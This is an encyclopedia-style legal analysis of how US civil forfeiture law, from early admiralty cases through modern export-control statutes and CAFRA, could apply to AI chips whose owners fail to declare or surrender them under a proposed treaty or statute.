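# Civil Forfeiture of Undeclared or Unsurrendered AI Chips

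## Forfeiture in rem and the duty to declare and surrender AI chips

In civil forfeiture, the government takes property because of its link to an offense, without paying compensation or needing a criminal conviction. In the United States, if someone contests the forfeiture, the government has to win a lawsuit in which the property itself is the defendant. If nobody does, an agency can often declare the property forfeited without going to court. Congress first applied civil forfeiture to ships and cargoes involved in customs offenses, soon after the Constitution was adopted, and later statutes extended it to almost every kind of property.

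An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, used to train or run AI models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, so some proposals for limiting AI development begin by counting and locating them. If a treaty or statute required owners to declare their chips and hand them over, some owners would hide them. A government could respond by suing the hidden chips themselves under long-established forfeiture law. As of December 2026, a general duty to declare or surrender AI chips appears to exist only in proposals.

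### Suing a thing

On January 15, 2026, the United States filed a forfeiture suit against two shipping containers and their contents. The case, *United States v. Two Shipping Containers with Identification Numbers NONU1047916 and NONU9097390 and Any Items Contained Therein*, has no human or corporate defendant. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2026), the containers held mobile classrooms that the Test Flying Academy of South Africa had built for the Chinese military, using American flight-simulator software and technical data on a Boeing patrol aircraft. Authorities had seized the containers from a Chinese-owned ship in Singapore in November 2024, The Citizen reported in *US accuses SA company of smuggling military technology in containers*. The academy denies wrongdoing.

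Lawyers call such a case in rem (against a thing), as opposed to in personam (against a person or company). In an in rem case, the government files a sworn complaint that describes the property, the alleged offenses and the statutes that make the property forfeitable. It then asks the court for an arrest warrant, which officers execute on the property. The court's power comes from its authority over the property, so the academy takes part only if it comes forward as a claimant, asserting a legal interest in it. The government still has to prove its case, as the Justice Department's *United States Files Forfeiture Action Against Two Anti-Submarine Warfare Crew Trainers* states. The complaint against the trainers relies on several export-control and customs statutes, some of which could also apply to AI chips shipped abroad unlawfully.

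The in personam route is quite different. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on a three-count indictment. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026). The government had to identify and arrest him, and it must now prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

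The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023) divides forfeiture into criminal forfeiture, which is in personam and requires the owner's conviction, and civil forfeiture, which is in rem. Civil forfeiture can be judicial or administrative. In judicial forfeiture, a court decides a case like the one against the containers. In administrative forfeiture, the agency itself declares the property forfeited because nobody has filed a claim in time. Congress often allows this for uncontested cases to avoid trials. If prosecutors cannot find and convict the owner of hidden chips, criminal forfeiture fails, but civil forfeiture can still go ahead, and an owner who wants to stay hidden has a reason not to contest it.

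### Why courts came to sue ships

English law had three older practices that resemble modern forfeiture. Under the deodand, the Crown confiscated an object that had killed somebody, such as a cart or an ox. Under forfeiture of estate, a convicted felon or traitor lost all lands and goods. Under various trade and revenue statutes, the courts of Admiralty and Exchequer condemned smuggled goods and the ships that carried them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that present American law clearly descends from the trade and revenue statutes, although American writers often cite the deodand.

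Those statutes addressed the problem that a merchant could send a cargo past the customs house without ever coming within the jurisdiction himself. The court in *United States v. Ten Cases* quoted the admiralty writer Benedict, who said that in many such cases vessels and goods "are the only things within the reach of the courts".

In the leading early decision, *The Palmyra* (1827), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the government had to convict somebody of piracy before a court could condemn the ship. An American warship had captured the Palmyra, an armed brig with a Spanish privateer's commission, in August 1822, after its crew plundered two merchant vessels. The government sued the brig in Charleston under an 1819 act that let courts condemn any vessel from which a piratical attack had been made. Justice Joseph Story accepted that at common law a felon's goods passed to the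 Crown only on conviction, because their loss was a consequence of the judgment. But he wrote that statutory forfeitures had never worked that way, because "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender." He also noted that Congress had set no personal punishment for the acts the 1819 statute covered, so requiring a conviction would have made forfeiture impossible. The brig still went back to its claimants, because the justices could not agree on the facts. They did agree that the captors had good grounds for suspicion, and they struck out an award of $10,288.58 in damages.

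Seventeen years later, in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also cited as *Harmony v. United States*, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to owners whom the government conceded were innocent. The brig had left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, but her captain, Joseph Nunez, chased and fired on other ships and took goods and money from a Portuguese vessel. The Court condemned the brig despite the owners' innocence. It explained that admiralty courts treat the vessel as the offender because this is "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence", and that courts had long done so in smuggling and embargo cases. The opinion quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that inanimate matter can commit no offence but answered that a ship acts through her master and crew.

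The owners of the Malek Adhel also owned its cargo, and they got the cargo back. The 1819 act referred only to vessels, and the Court would not extend a penal statute beyond its words. A modern forfeiture law that referred only to "chips" would invite the same argument about the servers and networking equipment around them.

These two decisions support the argument from reach only indirectly. In both, claimants appeared in court to ask for their ship, so neither case involved a missing owner. The Court based its decision in *The Palmyra* on what Congress had enacted, and the necessity it cited in *Malek Adhel* was the need to suppress wrongs at sea, whoever owned the ship. The problem of missing owners explains why governments wanted the power to forfeit property in rem. The decisions established that this power requires no conviction and, unless a statute provides otherwise, no guilty owner.

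### Owners out of reach, chips within it

An AI chip, like a foreign merchant's cargo, can be in one country while its owner is in another. The company that owns the servers may have a foreign address, and the people who control the company may be abroad or unknown. The hardware is still in a particular building and draws power there.

Intermediary companies are already common in the illegal chip trade. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes four prosecutions from November 2025 to October 2026, with eleven people charged. In each, a front company bought the hardware, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the goods on to China. One of the fronts was a real estate firm in Tampa. The cases show how easily a buyer can put a company between the chips and the person who controls them. They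 also show where the analogy with ships is limited. An in rem action can proceed without the owner, but it doesn't help when the chips themselves have reached China and are out of an American court's reach.

Foreign cooperation sometimes closes that gap. In 2022 Argentina was holding a Boeing aircraft that Iran's Mahan Air had transferred to a Venezuelan state-owned cargo airline, allegedly in breach of American export controls. A court in Washington issued a seizure warrant that July, Argentine authorities enforced it, and the government filed a civil forfeiture complaint in October. The Justice Department's *Former Iranian-Owned Boeing Aircraft Successfully Returned* reports that the aircraft was returned. But a few racks of servers are easier to hide than an aircraft, and a duty to declare chips would have to deal mostly with hardware that nobody has found yet.

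### The duty that owners would be breaking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a fairly complete model for such a duty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development short of superintelligence. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Its Article V applies to each "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running continuously, sixteen of them would take about two years to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the size above which the draft bans training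 altogether.

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to locate and inventory its covered clusters, consolidate them in declared facilities open to inspection, and submit a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type, quantity and interconnections, along with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. Serial numbers would be useful in a forfeiture case because the government has to specify exactly which objects it is suing. Officers could also check a seized chip with a serial number against the register to see whether anybody had declared it.

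All these duties fall on states. A company that kept 64 chips in a warehouse would not be breaking the treaty, and an American court would have nothing to enforce against it until Congress passed a law. Scher and colleagues expect the need for legislation, and in their notes to Article V they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, through which Congress applied an earlier treaty to private firms. They also mention the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it. The draft does not require the government to take title to the chips, however. Large data centers could stay privately owned under monitoring, and the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

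The draft offers less on domestic enforcement. According to the notes, states can check distributors' sales records, interview data center technicians, send law enforcement to investigate suspected concealment, and require owners to report clusters. Appendix D, which deals with finding and consolidating chips, adds sting operations, black-market monitoring and whistleblower programs. It also proposes that, as inducements, governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who house them in monitored facilities. Neither the notes nor the appendix mentions forfeiture or sets a penalty for an owner who hides chips.

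This looks like a real gap because the plan relies heavily on owners' reports for small clusters. Appendix D requires every owner above the threshold to report from the first day, but it gives the authorities two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, well past the 120 days in Article V. Scher and colleagues estimate that satellites and electricity records are no use at that size, and inspections become less dependable towards the bottom of the range. An owner deciding whether to report would know that the authorities might not find the cluster for a long time.

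A surrender duty would legally require owners to declare their AI chips and deliver them to a monitored facility or for destruction. Undeclared chips are those that fall under the duty but that their holder has not reported. Congress has not enacted such a duty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a bill that would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development, but the bill has not been enacted either. If a surrender duty followed the draft treaty, owners who complied would keep their title or receive payment. Forfeiture would deny both to owners who hid their chips.

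### Sixty-four chips

In a hypothetical case, a shell company owns 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices. The lender that financed the purchase holds a security interest in them. The chips run in another firm's data center, which supplies space and power and may not know what its customers' machines contain. The surrender duty is in force, and the company has reported nothing.

The holding is four times the threshold. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, the chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six months. The company might try to escape the duty by splitting them into four lots of 16 in separate buildings, so that no lot exceeds the threshold. Article V forbids states to break up clusters for this purpose, and a national statute would need a similar rule for owners.

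If a prosecutor charged the shell company, the defendant might have no staff and no assets except the chips, and the people behind it might be in another country. In an in rem action, the government would name the 64 accelerators as defendants, and officers could remove them from the data center before anyone knew who controlled the company. To get them back, someone would have to come forward and assert the company's interest in them. The lender may have done nothing wrong, much like the owners of the Malek Adhel, who lost their ship anyway. It would have to rely on the innocent-owner defense that Congress created in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000.

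## Which existing export and customs laws allow AI chips to be forfeited

Whether the lender can use that defense depends on which statute the government sues under, because CAFRA does not cover every forfeiture statute. Five titles of the U.S. Code contain provisions for forfeiting unlawfully exported goods, and these provisions date from 1917 to 2018. None of them mentions AI chips, but most apply to goods of any kind. They differ mainly in what triggers forfeiture. One requires only a planned export, while others require an attempted or completed export, a payment connected to a crime, or a conviction.

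### Chips on their way out of the country

The oldest provision, section 401 of Title 22, covers arms "or other articles", despite its heading in the U.S. Code, *§ 401. Illegal exportation of war materials*. The Secretary of the Treasury, or anyone the President authorizes, may seize such articles if someone tries to export them unlawfully, or if there is probable cause to believe that someone intends to or already has. In 1997 Congress added a separate power for the Secretary of Commerce, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse §§ 402 to 405*. It covers any commodity or technology other than arms that someone is exporting, or intends to export, unlawfully, but it does not mention goods that have already left. OpenJurist's *22 USC 401* shows that both powers extend to the ships, vehicles and aircraft that carry the goods. Whatever officials seize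 "shall be forfeited" under customs law procedures.

The reference to intention matters most for AI chips because officials could seize a crate of H100s in California before it reached the port, if they had good evidence of a plan to send it abroad without a required license. The government has sued semiconductor hardware before. CounselStack lists a 1981 appeals court decision, *United States v. Various Pieces of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, among the cases on section 401.

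Section 1595a(d) of Title 19, which Congress added in 2006, requires slightly more than a plan, because someone must have exported merchandise "contrary to law" or attempted to. But it covers more property. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1595a. Aiding unlawful importation*, the government can take the merchandise, its proceeds or its value, as well as any property used to help export the merchandise or, before that, to buy, move, hide or sell it. A smuggler who had already delivered the chips might therefore lose the buyer's payment and the van that took them to the airport. On paper, officials have no discretion, because such property "shall be seized and forfeited".

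### ECRA and the provisions that need a conviction

ECRA has one civil and one criminal forfeiture provision. The civil provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, lets the Secretary of Commerce inspect, search, detain or seize items "subject to controls" under the statute, as well as vehicles and vessels that officers believe contain unlawful exports. Subsection (j) makes anything seized this way subject to forfeiture "in accordance with applicable law" and adopts the procedures in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 981*. Officers normally need a warrant, which they obtain in the same way as a search warrant. They can act without one if a court has already issued an arrest warrant for the property in a forfeiture suit, or if they have probable cause and an exception to the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement applies.

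The criminal provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, applies only after a court convicts someone of willfully violating an export control. That person then forfeits the items they exported or meant to export, anything they used in the violation, and the gross proceeds. The provision covers only the convicted person's own property, so it should not affect a lender's interest.

Section 305 of Title 13 also allows forfeiture only after a conviction. Exporters generally have to file shipment information through the government's Automated Export System, and anyone who knowingly files false information, or knowingly fails to file, commits a crime. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 305. Penalties for unlawful export information activities*, a person convicted of this can lose their interest in the goods, the property they used in the export and the proceeds. A smuggler who describes AI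 servers as something else on the form would risk this forfeiture. Without a conviction, section 305 allows only a civil fine.

### Payments and proceeds

Section 981(a)(1)(A) of Title 18 allows forfeiture of any property involved in a money-laundering transaction, and anything traceable to that property. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1956* makes it a crime to send money into or out of the country to promote certain offenses, even if the money was legally obtained. A buyer in Hong Kong who wired $2 million to an American seller for chips to smuggle could commit this crime before any chips were shipped. The government could then argue that the chips were involved in the transaction and are therefore subject to forfeiture.

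Subparagraph (C) covers the proceeds of a long list of crimes. Chips fit it less well, because the proceeds of a smuggling sale are usually the money the buyer paid. Chips would count as proceeds if, for example, a smuggler had bought them with the profits of earlier sales.

Both subparagraphs depend on a list of offenses in section 1956, known as "specified unlawful activity". The list includes smuggling goods out of the United States, criminal violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict trade during a declared emergency. It does not name ECRA, and still cites the penalties section of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repealed when it passed ECRA in 2018. An editorial note in the U.S. Code directs readers to ECRA's penalties, but a note cannot amend the list. The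 omission probably matters little, since somebody who knowingly exports chips in breach of ECRA is also smuggling them. A prosecutor who relied on ECRA alone might still have to argue that the list covers it.

The list also covers some offenses against foreign law, including export-control violations involving items under American export controls, if part of the financial transaction takes place in the United States. This could apply to a broker who moves chips through Southeast Asia in breach of local law and is paid through an American bank.

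### Which of these statutes CAFRA covers

CAFRA protects owners in cases under a "civil forfeiture statute", which the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 983* defines as any federal provision for forfeiture other than as a sentence for a crime. The government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the property is forfeitable. An innocent owner keeps their interest in the property. Owners can also ask for the property back while the case continues if losing it would cause substantial hardship, such as stopping a business from operating.

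But the definition excludes all of Title 19, section 401 of Title 22, IEEPA, the Trading with the Enemy Act, sanctions legislation on North Korea, and the main tax and food and drug statutes. It does not exclude ECRA, whose civil provision appears to meet the definition because it requires no conviction. ECRA's use of section 981's procedures is consistent with that reading. Congress may not have planned this result. Before ECRA, the government had kept export controls in force under IEEPA, which is excluded, and Congress last amended the list of exclusions in 2016, two years before it passed ECRA.

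| Provision | Trigger | Property it reaches | Procedure | Civil forfeiture statute under CAFRA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(5) and (j) (ECRA) | Commerce officers seize items subject to export controls, or vehicles and vessels they believe contain unlawful exports | Whatever the officers seize | Civil, under 18 U.S.C. 981 | Yes, on its wording |
| 50 U.S.C. 4819(d) (ECRA) | Conviction for willfully violating an export control | The convicted person's exported items, tools and proceeds | Criminal | No |
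| 22 U.S.C. 401 | Intended, attempted or actual unlawful export | The goods and the vessel, vehicle or aircraft | Civil, under customs law | No, an exception names it |
| 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d) | Attempted or completed unlawful export | The goods, their proceeds or value, and property that helped | Civil, under customs law | No, an exception covers all of Title 19 |
| 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(A) | Money-laundering transaction | Property involved in it or traceable to that property | Civil, under 18 U.S.C. 981 | Yes |
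| 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(C) | A listed crime, including smuggling from the United States | Proceeds | Civil, under 18 U.S.C. 981 | Yes |
| 13 U.S.C. 305 | Conviction for a false or missing export filing | The convicted person's interest in the goods, property used in the export, and proceeds | Criminal | No |

Older customs rules still apply under the statutes excepted from CAFRA. Under Section 1615 of Title 19, the government generally has to show only probable cause, and the claimant must then prove that the property is not forfeitable. A blameless lender could not use CAFRA's innocent-owner defense and might have to ask for remission, the agency's discretionary return of forfeited property or its value.

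The government can therefore influence an owner's defenses through its choice of statute. If its evidence supports a case under both section 401 and section 981(a)(1)(A), it can plead only section 401, and the owner then cannot use CAFRA's defense. Even if it pleads both, an innocent lender could win under section 981 and still lose the chips under section 401.

### How one complaint combines them

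The suit against the two shipping containers, case 26-CV-120 in the federal district court in Washington, relies on several of these statutes and shows why prosecutors want more than one. According to the Justice Department, American authorities took possession of the trainers in Singapore around October 27, 2024, slightly earlier than The Citizen reported, and the trainers reached the United States the following January. The South African academy had shipped them from South Africa, so they had apparently never been in the United States before. The academy's alleged export from the United States was the flight-simulator software.

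The complaint lists eight software purchases from one American company between April 2022 and July 2024, for a total of $998.50. The Commerce Department put the software in EAR99, a residual category for items that usually need no export license. It needed a license here because the department had added the academy to its Entity List in June 2023. The list imposes license requirements on particular foreign organizations. Only four of the purchases, worth $719.90, came after the listing.

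The academy's team then allegedly added the Boeing data. Under American arms-export rules, controlled data stays controlled after it becomes part of another product. State Department officials concluded that the trainers were themselves defense articles, which the academy could not lawfully send to China.

The complaint has four counts:

- **Money laundering, under section 981(a)(1)(A).** The academy's team allegedly sent the purchase price from abroad to an American bank account in order to promote smuggling and arms-export violations. This count lets the government connect the trainers to a crime through the payments, even though the trainers were built elsewhere.
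- **Proceeds, under section 981(a)(1)(C).** For unlawful activities, the definition of proceeds includes property that somebody obtains indirectly as a result of the offense. The government treats the trainers as property of this kind.
- **Unlawful arms exports, under section 401 and a related regulation.** This count depends on the trainers' military character and requires no suspicious payment.
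- **Goods exported contrary to law, under section 1595a(d).** Here the government can argue in the alternative that the trainers were the exported merchandise, its proceeds or value, or property that facilitated the export.

Each count has difficulties that another might avoid. Section 1956 gives American courts jurisdiction over laundering abroad only if the transactions involve more than $10,000, and the listed purchases totaled less than $1,000. The government could answer that this limit does not apply because a payment into an American bank account is domestic conduct. The last two counts rely on statutes about exports from the United States, and those statutes fit the software better than the trainers. The Justice Department also acknowledges that somebody removed the software from the computers before shipment, although traces remained.

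The government alleges that the academy violated ECRA, and the complaint's introduction cites section 4820(j) as a ground for forfeiture, but none of the four counts relies on that provision. For the money-laundering and proceeds counts, the government names smuggling and arms-export violations as the underlying crimes, not the ECRA violation. Prosecutors may have done this because ECRA is not on the list in section 1956, but they don't explain their choice.

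An owner's defenses would vary by count. CAFRA puts the burden of proof on the government for the first two counts, but under the customs rule the government might only have to show probable cause for the other two. A company that had innocently financed the trainers could use CAFRA's innocent-owner defense against the first two counts but would need a different defense against the others.

The containers held computers with Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics processors, which the government would also get because the suit covers everything inside the containers. The government does not allege that anyone bought or exported the processors unlawfully. Several of the modern statutes, unlike the 1819 act in the Malek Adhel case, allow forfeiture of a whole installation if it was involved in the offense.

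Prosecutors could file the case in Washington because the academy had failed to seek licenses from agencies located there. If a surrender duty required owners to send their declarations to an agency in Washington, the government might use the same reasoning to bring cases there about chips hidden anywhere in the country.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has filed a claim to the trainers or the court has ruled. The facts above are the government's allegations.

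### The 64 chips, if someone tries to export them

Suppose the people behind the shell company agree to sell its 64 H100s to a buyer in China without the required export license. While the chips are still in the data center, section 401 applies if officials have probable cause to believe the company intends to export them. If the buyer has sent money from abroad to pay for the smuggling, section 981(a)(1)(A) may also apply. Section 1595a(d) applies once the company attempts the export, for instance by handing the crates to a freight company with false papers.

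After the chips have left the country, the government can use more statutes but may have nothing to seize. It could still seek forfeiture of the payment, as proceeds under section 981(a)(1)(C) or section 1595a(d), if the money is in an American account. ECRA's criminal forfeiture and section 305 would help only if prosecutors could convict someone who owned an interest in the chips or the money.

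A lender that knew nothing about the sale could be worse off if officials stopped the export at the planning stage than if they waited and sued for laundered money. At the planning stage, section 401 may be the only statute that clearly applies, and it lacks CAFRA's innocent-owner defense. The firm that runs the data center has a similar problem under section 1595a(d), which covers property that facilitates the concealment of goods before an unlawful export and could in principle include the firm's racks.

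### Undeclared chips that stay in the country

If the company instead keeps the chips running in the American data center and tells nobody about them, sections 401 and 1595a(d) do not apply, because nobody plans to export the chips. There is also no export filing to falsify under section 305 and no smuggling offense to support a case under section 981. Breaking a surrender duty would be unlawful, but none of these statutes makes that a ground for forfeiture. The chips appear to be safe from all of them, except possibly ECRA.

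ECRA's seizure power is the hardest to rule out because, read literally, it would let the Commerce Department take undeclared chips out of a domestic warehouse today. In section 4820(a)(5), the references to unlawful exports come after the word "conveyances" and seem to describe what a vehicle or vessel must contain. For the items themselves, the text requires only that they be "subject to controls". An H100 in Ohio arguably meets that description, since export controls apply to this type of chip wherever it is kept. Subsection (j) makes anything seized under this power subject to forfeiture.

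That reading is too broad because it would let the department confiscate every controlled chip in the country, including those of companies that had obeyed every law. Several parts of the statute count against it. Congress granted the power "in order to enforce" ECRA, so a seizure should have some connection to a possible breach of export controls. Subsection (j) allows forfeiture only in accordance with applicable law, which suggests that the government must find its grounds elsewhere. The procedures it borrows from section 981 allow a warrantless seizure on probable cause only if there is reason to believe that the property is forfeitable, and CAFRA's innocent-owner rules assume that some illegal conduct gave rise to the case. A court would probably require an actual or expected export violation, though the government might still be able to detain chips for a while under section 4820(a)(5)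 to investigate one.

Another argument rests on ECRA's list of unlawful acts, which forbids anyone to store, conceal or use an item subject to export rules if they know a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This can apply inside the United States, but only if there is an export violation to know about. It is also unlawful to disobey a reporting requirement in the export regulations. If the Commerce Department required chip owners to report their holdings under those regulations, an owner who didn't report would violate ECRA, and the department would have a much stronger case for seizing the chips. It is unclear, however, whether a statute about exports authorizes a reporting rule for hardware that stays in the United States. The department could defend such a rule more easily as a way to detect smuggling than as the first step of a general surrender program.

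Import law allows forfeiture in fewer cases. Under section 1595a(c), officials must seize merchandise smuggled into the United States and may seize goods that arrive without a required import license. TSMC makes H100s in Taiwan, so all those in American data centers were imported, but an importer who declared them properly has broken no customs law. If Congress required import licenses for AI chips, section 1595a(c) would cover later shipments that arrived without one, but not chips already in the country.

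The shell company's loan might give the government a better basis for forfeiture. Section 981(a)(1)(C) makes the proceeds of bank fraud and false loan applications forfeitable. If the company lied to a bank about who controlled it or what it would do with the chips, and then bought them with the loan, the government could try to forfeit the chips as property traceable to the fraud. The U.S. Code allows forfeited property to go towards restoring a victim's losses, so this approach might also help the lender. It would not work against a company that borrowed honestly or paid cash.

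These statutes probably do not allow forfeiture of chips that an owner acquires lawfully, keeps in the United States and merely fails to declare. This conclusion is based on ECRA's text as of April 2026 and somewhat older editions of the customs and money-laundering provisions, so a more recent amendment could change it. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not changed the law, because Congress has not passed it. It is uncertain whether any other 2026 bill would make undeclared domestic chips forfeitable.

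## Drafting a forfeiture provision for undeclared chips

Congress could close that gap by making AI chips forfeitable if their holder has not declared them. It has written comparable provisions for certain guns, stills, gambling machines and weapons materials. None fits chips exactly, and they differ most in how much the government must prove about a person before it can take the property.

### Unregistered guns, stills and pinball machines

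The National Firearms Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled shotguns and a few other weapons. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may possess one unless it is registered to them in a federal register, and a conviction can bring up to ten years in prison. Forfeiture does not require a conviction. The U.S. Code's *Forfeitures* applies to "any firearm involved in any violation" of the relevant chapter. It mentions neither the owner's knowledge nor any defense, although its wording implies that officials will sometimes grant remission. An owner might still argue that some knowledge is necessary, because the Supreme Court held in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that possessing an unregistered machine gun is a crime only if the defendant knew the features that made it one. For ordinary guns, *Seizure and forfeiture*, a regulation of the federal firearms bureau (ATF), requires a knowing or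 willful violation in most cases.

Distillers must register every still they set up. Under the U.S. Code's *Forfeiture of distilled spirits not closed, marked, or branded* and the sections that follow it, the government can take an unregistered still and all the personal property that the person responsible for registering it controls in the same building or adjoining yard. The government doesn't have to prove any mental state. A separate paragraph, covering people who distill without a bond or intend to defraud the government of tax, extends forfeiture to land, including the land of anyone who knowingly let the distiller work there.

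The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dobbins's Distillery v. United States* (1878) concerned false records, not an unregistered still. The owner had leased his distillery to a man who, without the owner's knowledge, kept fraudulent books. The Court upheld the forfeiture of the distillery, its equipment and the land. It reasoned that the owner had given the tenant control by leasing him the property for distilling, and that the two of them could settle any loss between themselves. The trial judge had told the jury that forfeiture required fraud, but only the tenant's fraud counted. Congress has since narrowed the rule on false records, and now only the person required to keep the records forfeits an interest in the property.

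A firm that rents out data center space is in a similar position to that landlord. It knows that its customers run computers, but it may not know whether they have declared their chips. If a chip statute punished anyone who "knowingly" housed the machines, the firm could lose its building without knowing that anything was wrong. The statute should require knowledge that the chips were undeclared.

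For gambling machines, the duty to register falls on the operator. The U.S. Code requires officers to seize any gambling device possessed or used in violation of the federal gambling-devices law. In 1970 FBI agents seized 31 pinball machines from A. B. Fort, a Mississippi operator who had not registered with the Attorney General. Fort objected that nobody had warned him he could lose the machines. In *United States v. Various Gambling Devices* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that the government did not have to prove specific intent because he was in exactly the business Congress meant to regulate. Ten of the machines were older than the 1962 act he had broken, but he lost those too, because an operator who has to register must keep records of every machine he holds, whatever its age.

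That second ruling would help a government trying to collect chips that people bought before any surrender duty existed. Congress should still say expressly that the duty covers those chips. Fort had to register because he had received other machines after the act took effect, so an owner who had bought no chips since the chip law passed could try to distinguish the case.

In *United States v. Five Gambling Devices* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a forfeiture suit because prosecutors had not alleged that the machines crossed a state line or affected interstate commerce. The 1962 act therefore applies to operators who receive a device knowing that it has moved between states or from abroad. A chip statute could easily include a link to interstate or foreign commerce, since H100s come from Taiwan, but it should omit "knowing". Otherwise the government would have to prove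 what an unidentified owner knew about the chips' movements.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a poor model for forfeiture when owners are hard to find. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), the government can forfeit property only after a conviction, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* limits the offense to people who act knowingly. After a conviction, the forfeiture is very broad and covers any property that a person involved in the offense owned, possessed or used. The act provides a defense for property of a type and quantity that suits a permitted purpose. (Congress attached the defense to the subsection on procedure, apparently by mistake, instead of the one that lists the property.)

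The biological weapons statute is more useful. Under the U.S. Code's *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction*, a court can authorize the seizure of a biological agent, toxin or delivery system if it relates to a weapons offense, or if its type or quantity has "no apparent justification" for peaceful purposes. The second ground does not depend on what anyone knew. The matching crime in section 175, as GovInfo prints it, applies only to someone who "knowingly possesses" such material. The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and the owner can answer that the material is for a peaceful purpose and of a type and quantity reasonable for that purpose.

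The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is already a quantity test of this kind. But a peaceful-purpose defense would be a mistake for chips. A stock of anthrax far too large for a vaccine laboratory is evidence of its purpose, whereas 64 H100s can screen drug candidates one day and train a prohibited model the next. If owners could keep undeclared chips by showing a harmless current use, many could avoid the duty to surrender them.

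| Statute | What triggers forfeiture | Mental state | Defense | Civil forfeiture statute under CAFRA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 U.S.C. 5872 (firearms) | Any violation of the registration chapter | None named | None, but remission is possible | No, an exception covers the tax code |
| 26 U.S.C. 5615(1) (stills) | A still that its holder has not registered | None named | None named | No, for the same reason |
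| 15 U.S.C. 1177 (gambling devices) | Possession or use in violation of the act, for example by an unregistered operator | No specific intent, but the duty to register depends on knowing that a device moved in commerce | CAFRA's innocent-owner defense | Yes, on its wording |
| 18 U.S.C. 229B (chemical weapons) | Conviction | Knowing conduct | Permitted purpose, with a suitable type and quantity | No, it requires a conviction |
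| 18 U.S.C. 176 (biological weapons) | A link to a weapons offense, or an unjustified type or quantity | None for type or quantity | Peaceful purpose, with a reasonable type and quantity, and CAFRA's defense | Yes, on its wording |

### What should make a chip forfeitable

If non-declaration triggers forfeiture, the government has to prove that the surrender duty covers the chip and that the chip is not listed in the register. It can prove both without knowing who owns the chip or what the owner knew.

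The main objection is that the rule would also apply to people who made an honest mistake. In *Various Gambling Devices*, the Fifth Circuit had to distinguish *McKeehan v. United States*, a 1971 case in which another appeals court held that it was unconstitutional to take a collector's guns without notice, even though a new registration law technically applied to him. A company that rents out computing time on 64 H100s is more like the pinball operator, while a university laboratory with a mix of old processors is more like the collector and might easily miscalculate whether they add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to write to every buyer in the distributors' sales records and by allowing a grace period after the deadline.

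The statute should also say whether a late declaration saves the chips. In *Henderson's Distilled Spirits*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a statute makes forfeiture absolute, the government's right to the property dates from the wrongful act. Neither paying the tax afterwards nor having bought the spirits innocently was a defense. Under such a statute, an owner who missed the deadline for declaring chips by a week would gain nothing by coming forward. Congress could instead accept late declarations until officers arrive to inspect or seize the chips. Some owners would then wait for a rumor of an inspection to declare, but the government would still learn where their chips were, which is the aim of the duty. Penalties for lateness could discourage the delay.

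Late declarations create a Fifth Amendment problem because an owner who declares after the deadline admits to a breach. The Fifth Circuit's opinion describes Supreme Court cases on gambling taxes in which the government could not punish people, or take their money, for failing to file information that would have incriminated them. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the shell company could not rely on it, but an individual owner could. The usual solution is to bar prosecutors from using a declaration as evidence of earlier offenses, as Congress did for the firearms register in 1968.

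Missing the surrender date is a less serious breach if the owner has already declared the chips, because the government knows where they are and can ask a court to order their delivery. The owner may also have a good excuse, such as a lack of space at a monitored facility. Forfeiture seems reasonable only if the owner ignores a second written demand. An owner who moves declared chips without permission should be treated more strictly. The statute on stills provides a precedent, since it forfeits a still that somebody removes without giving a required notice.

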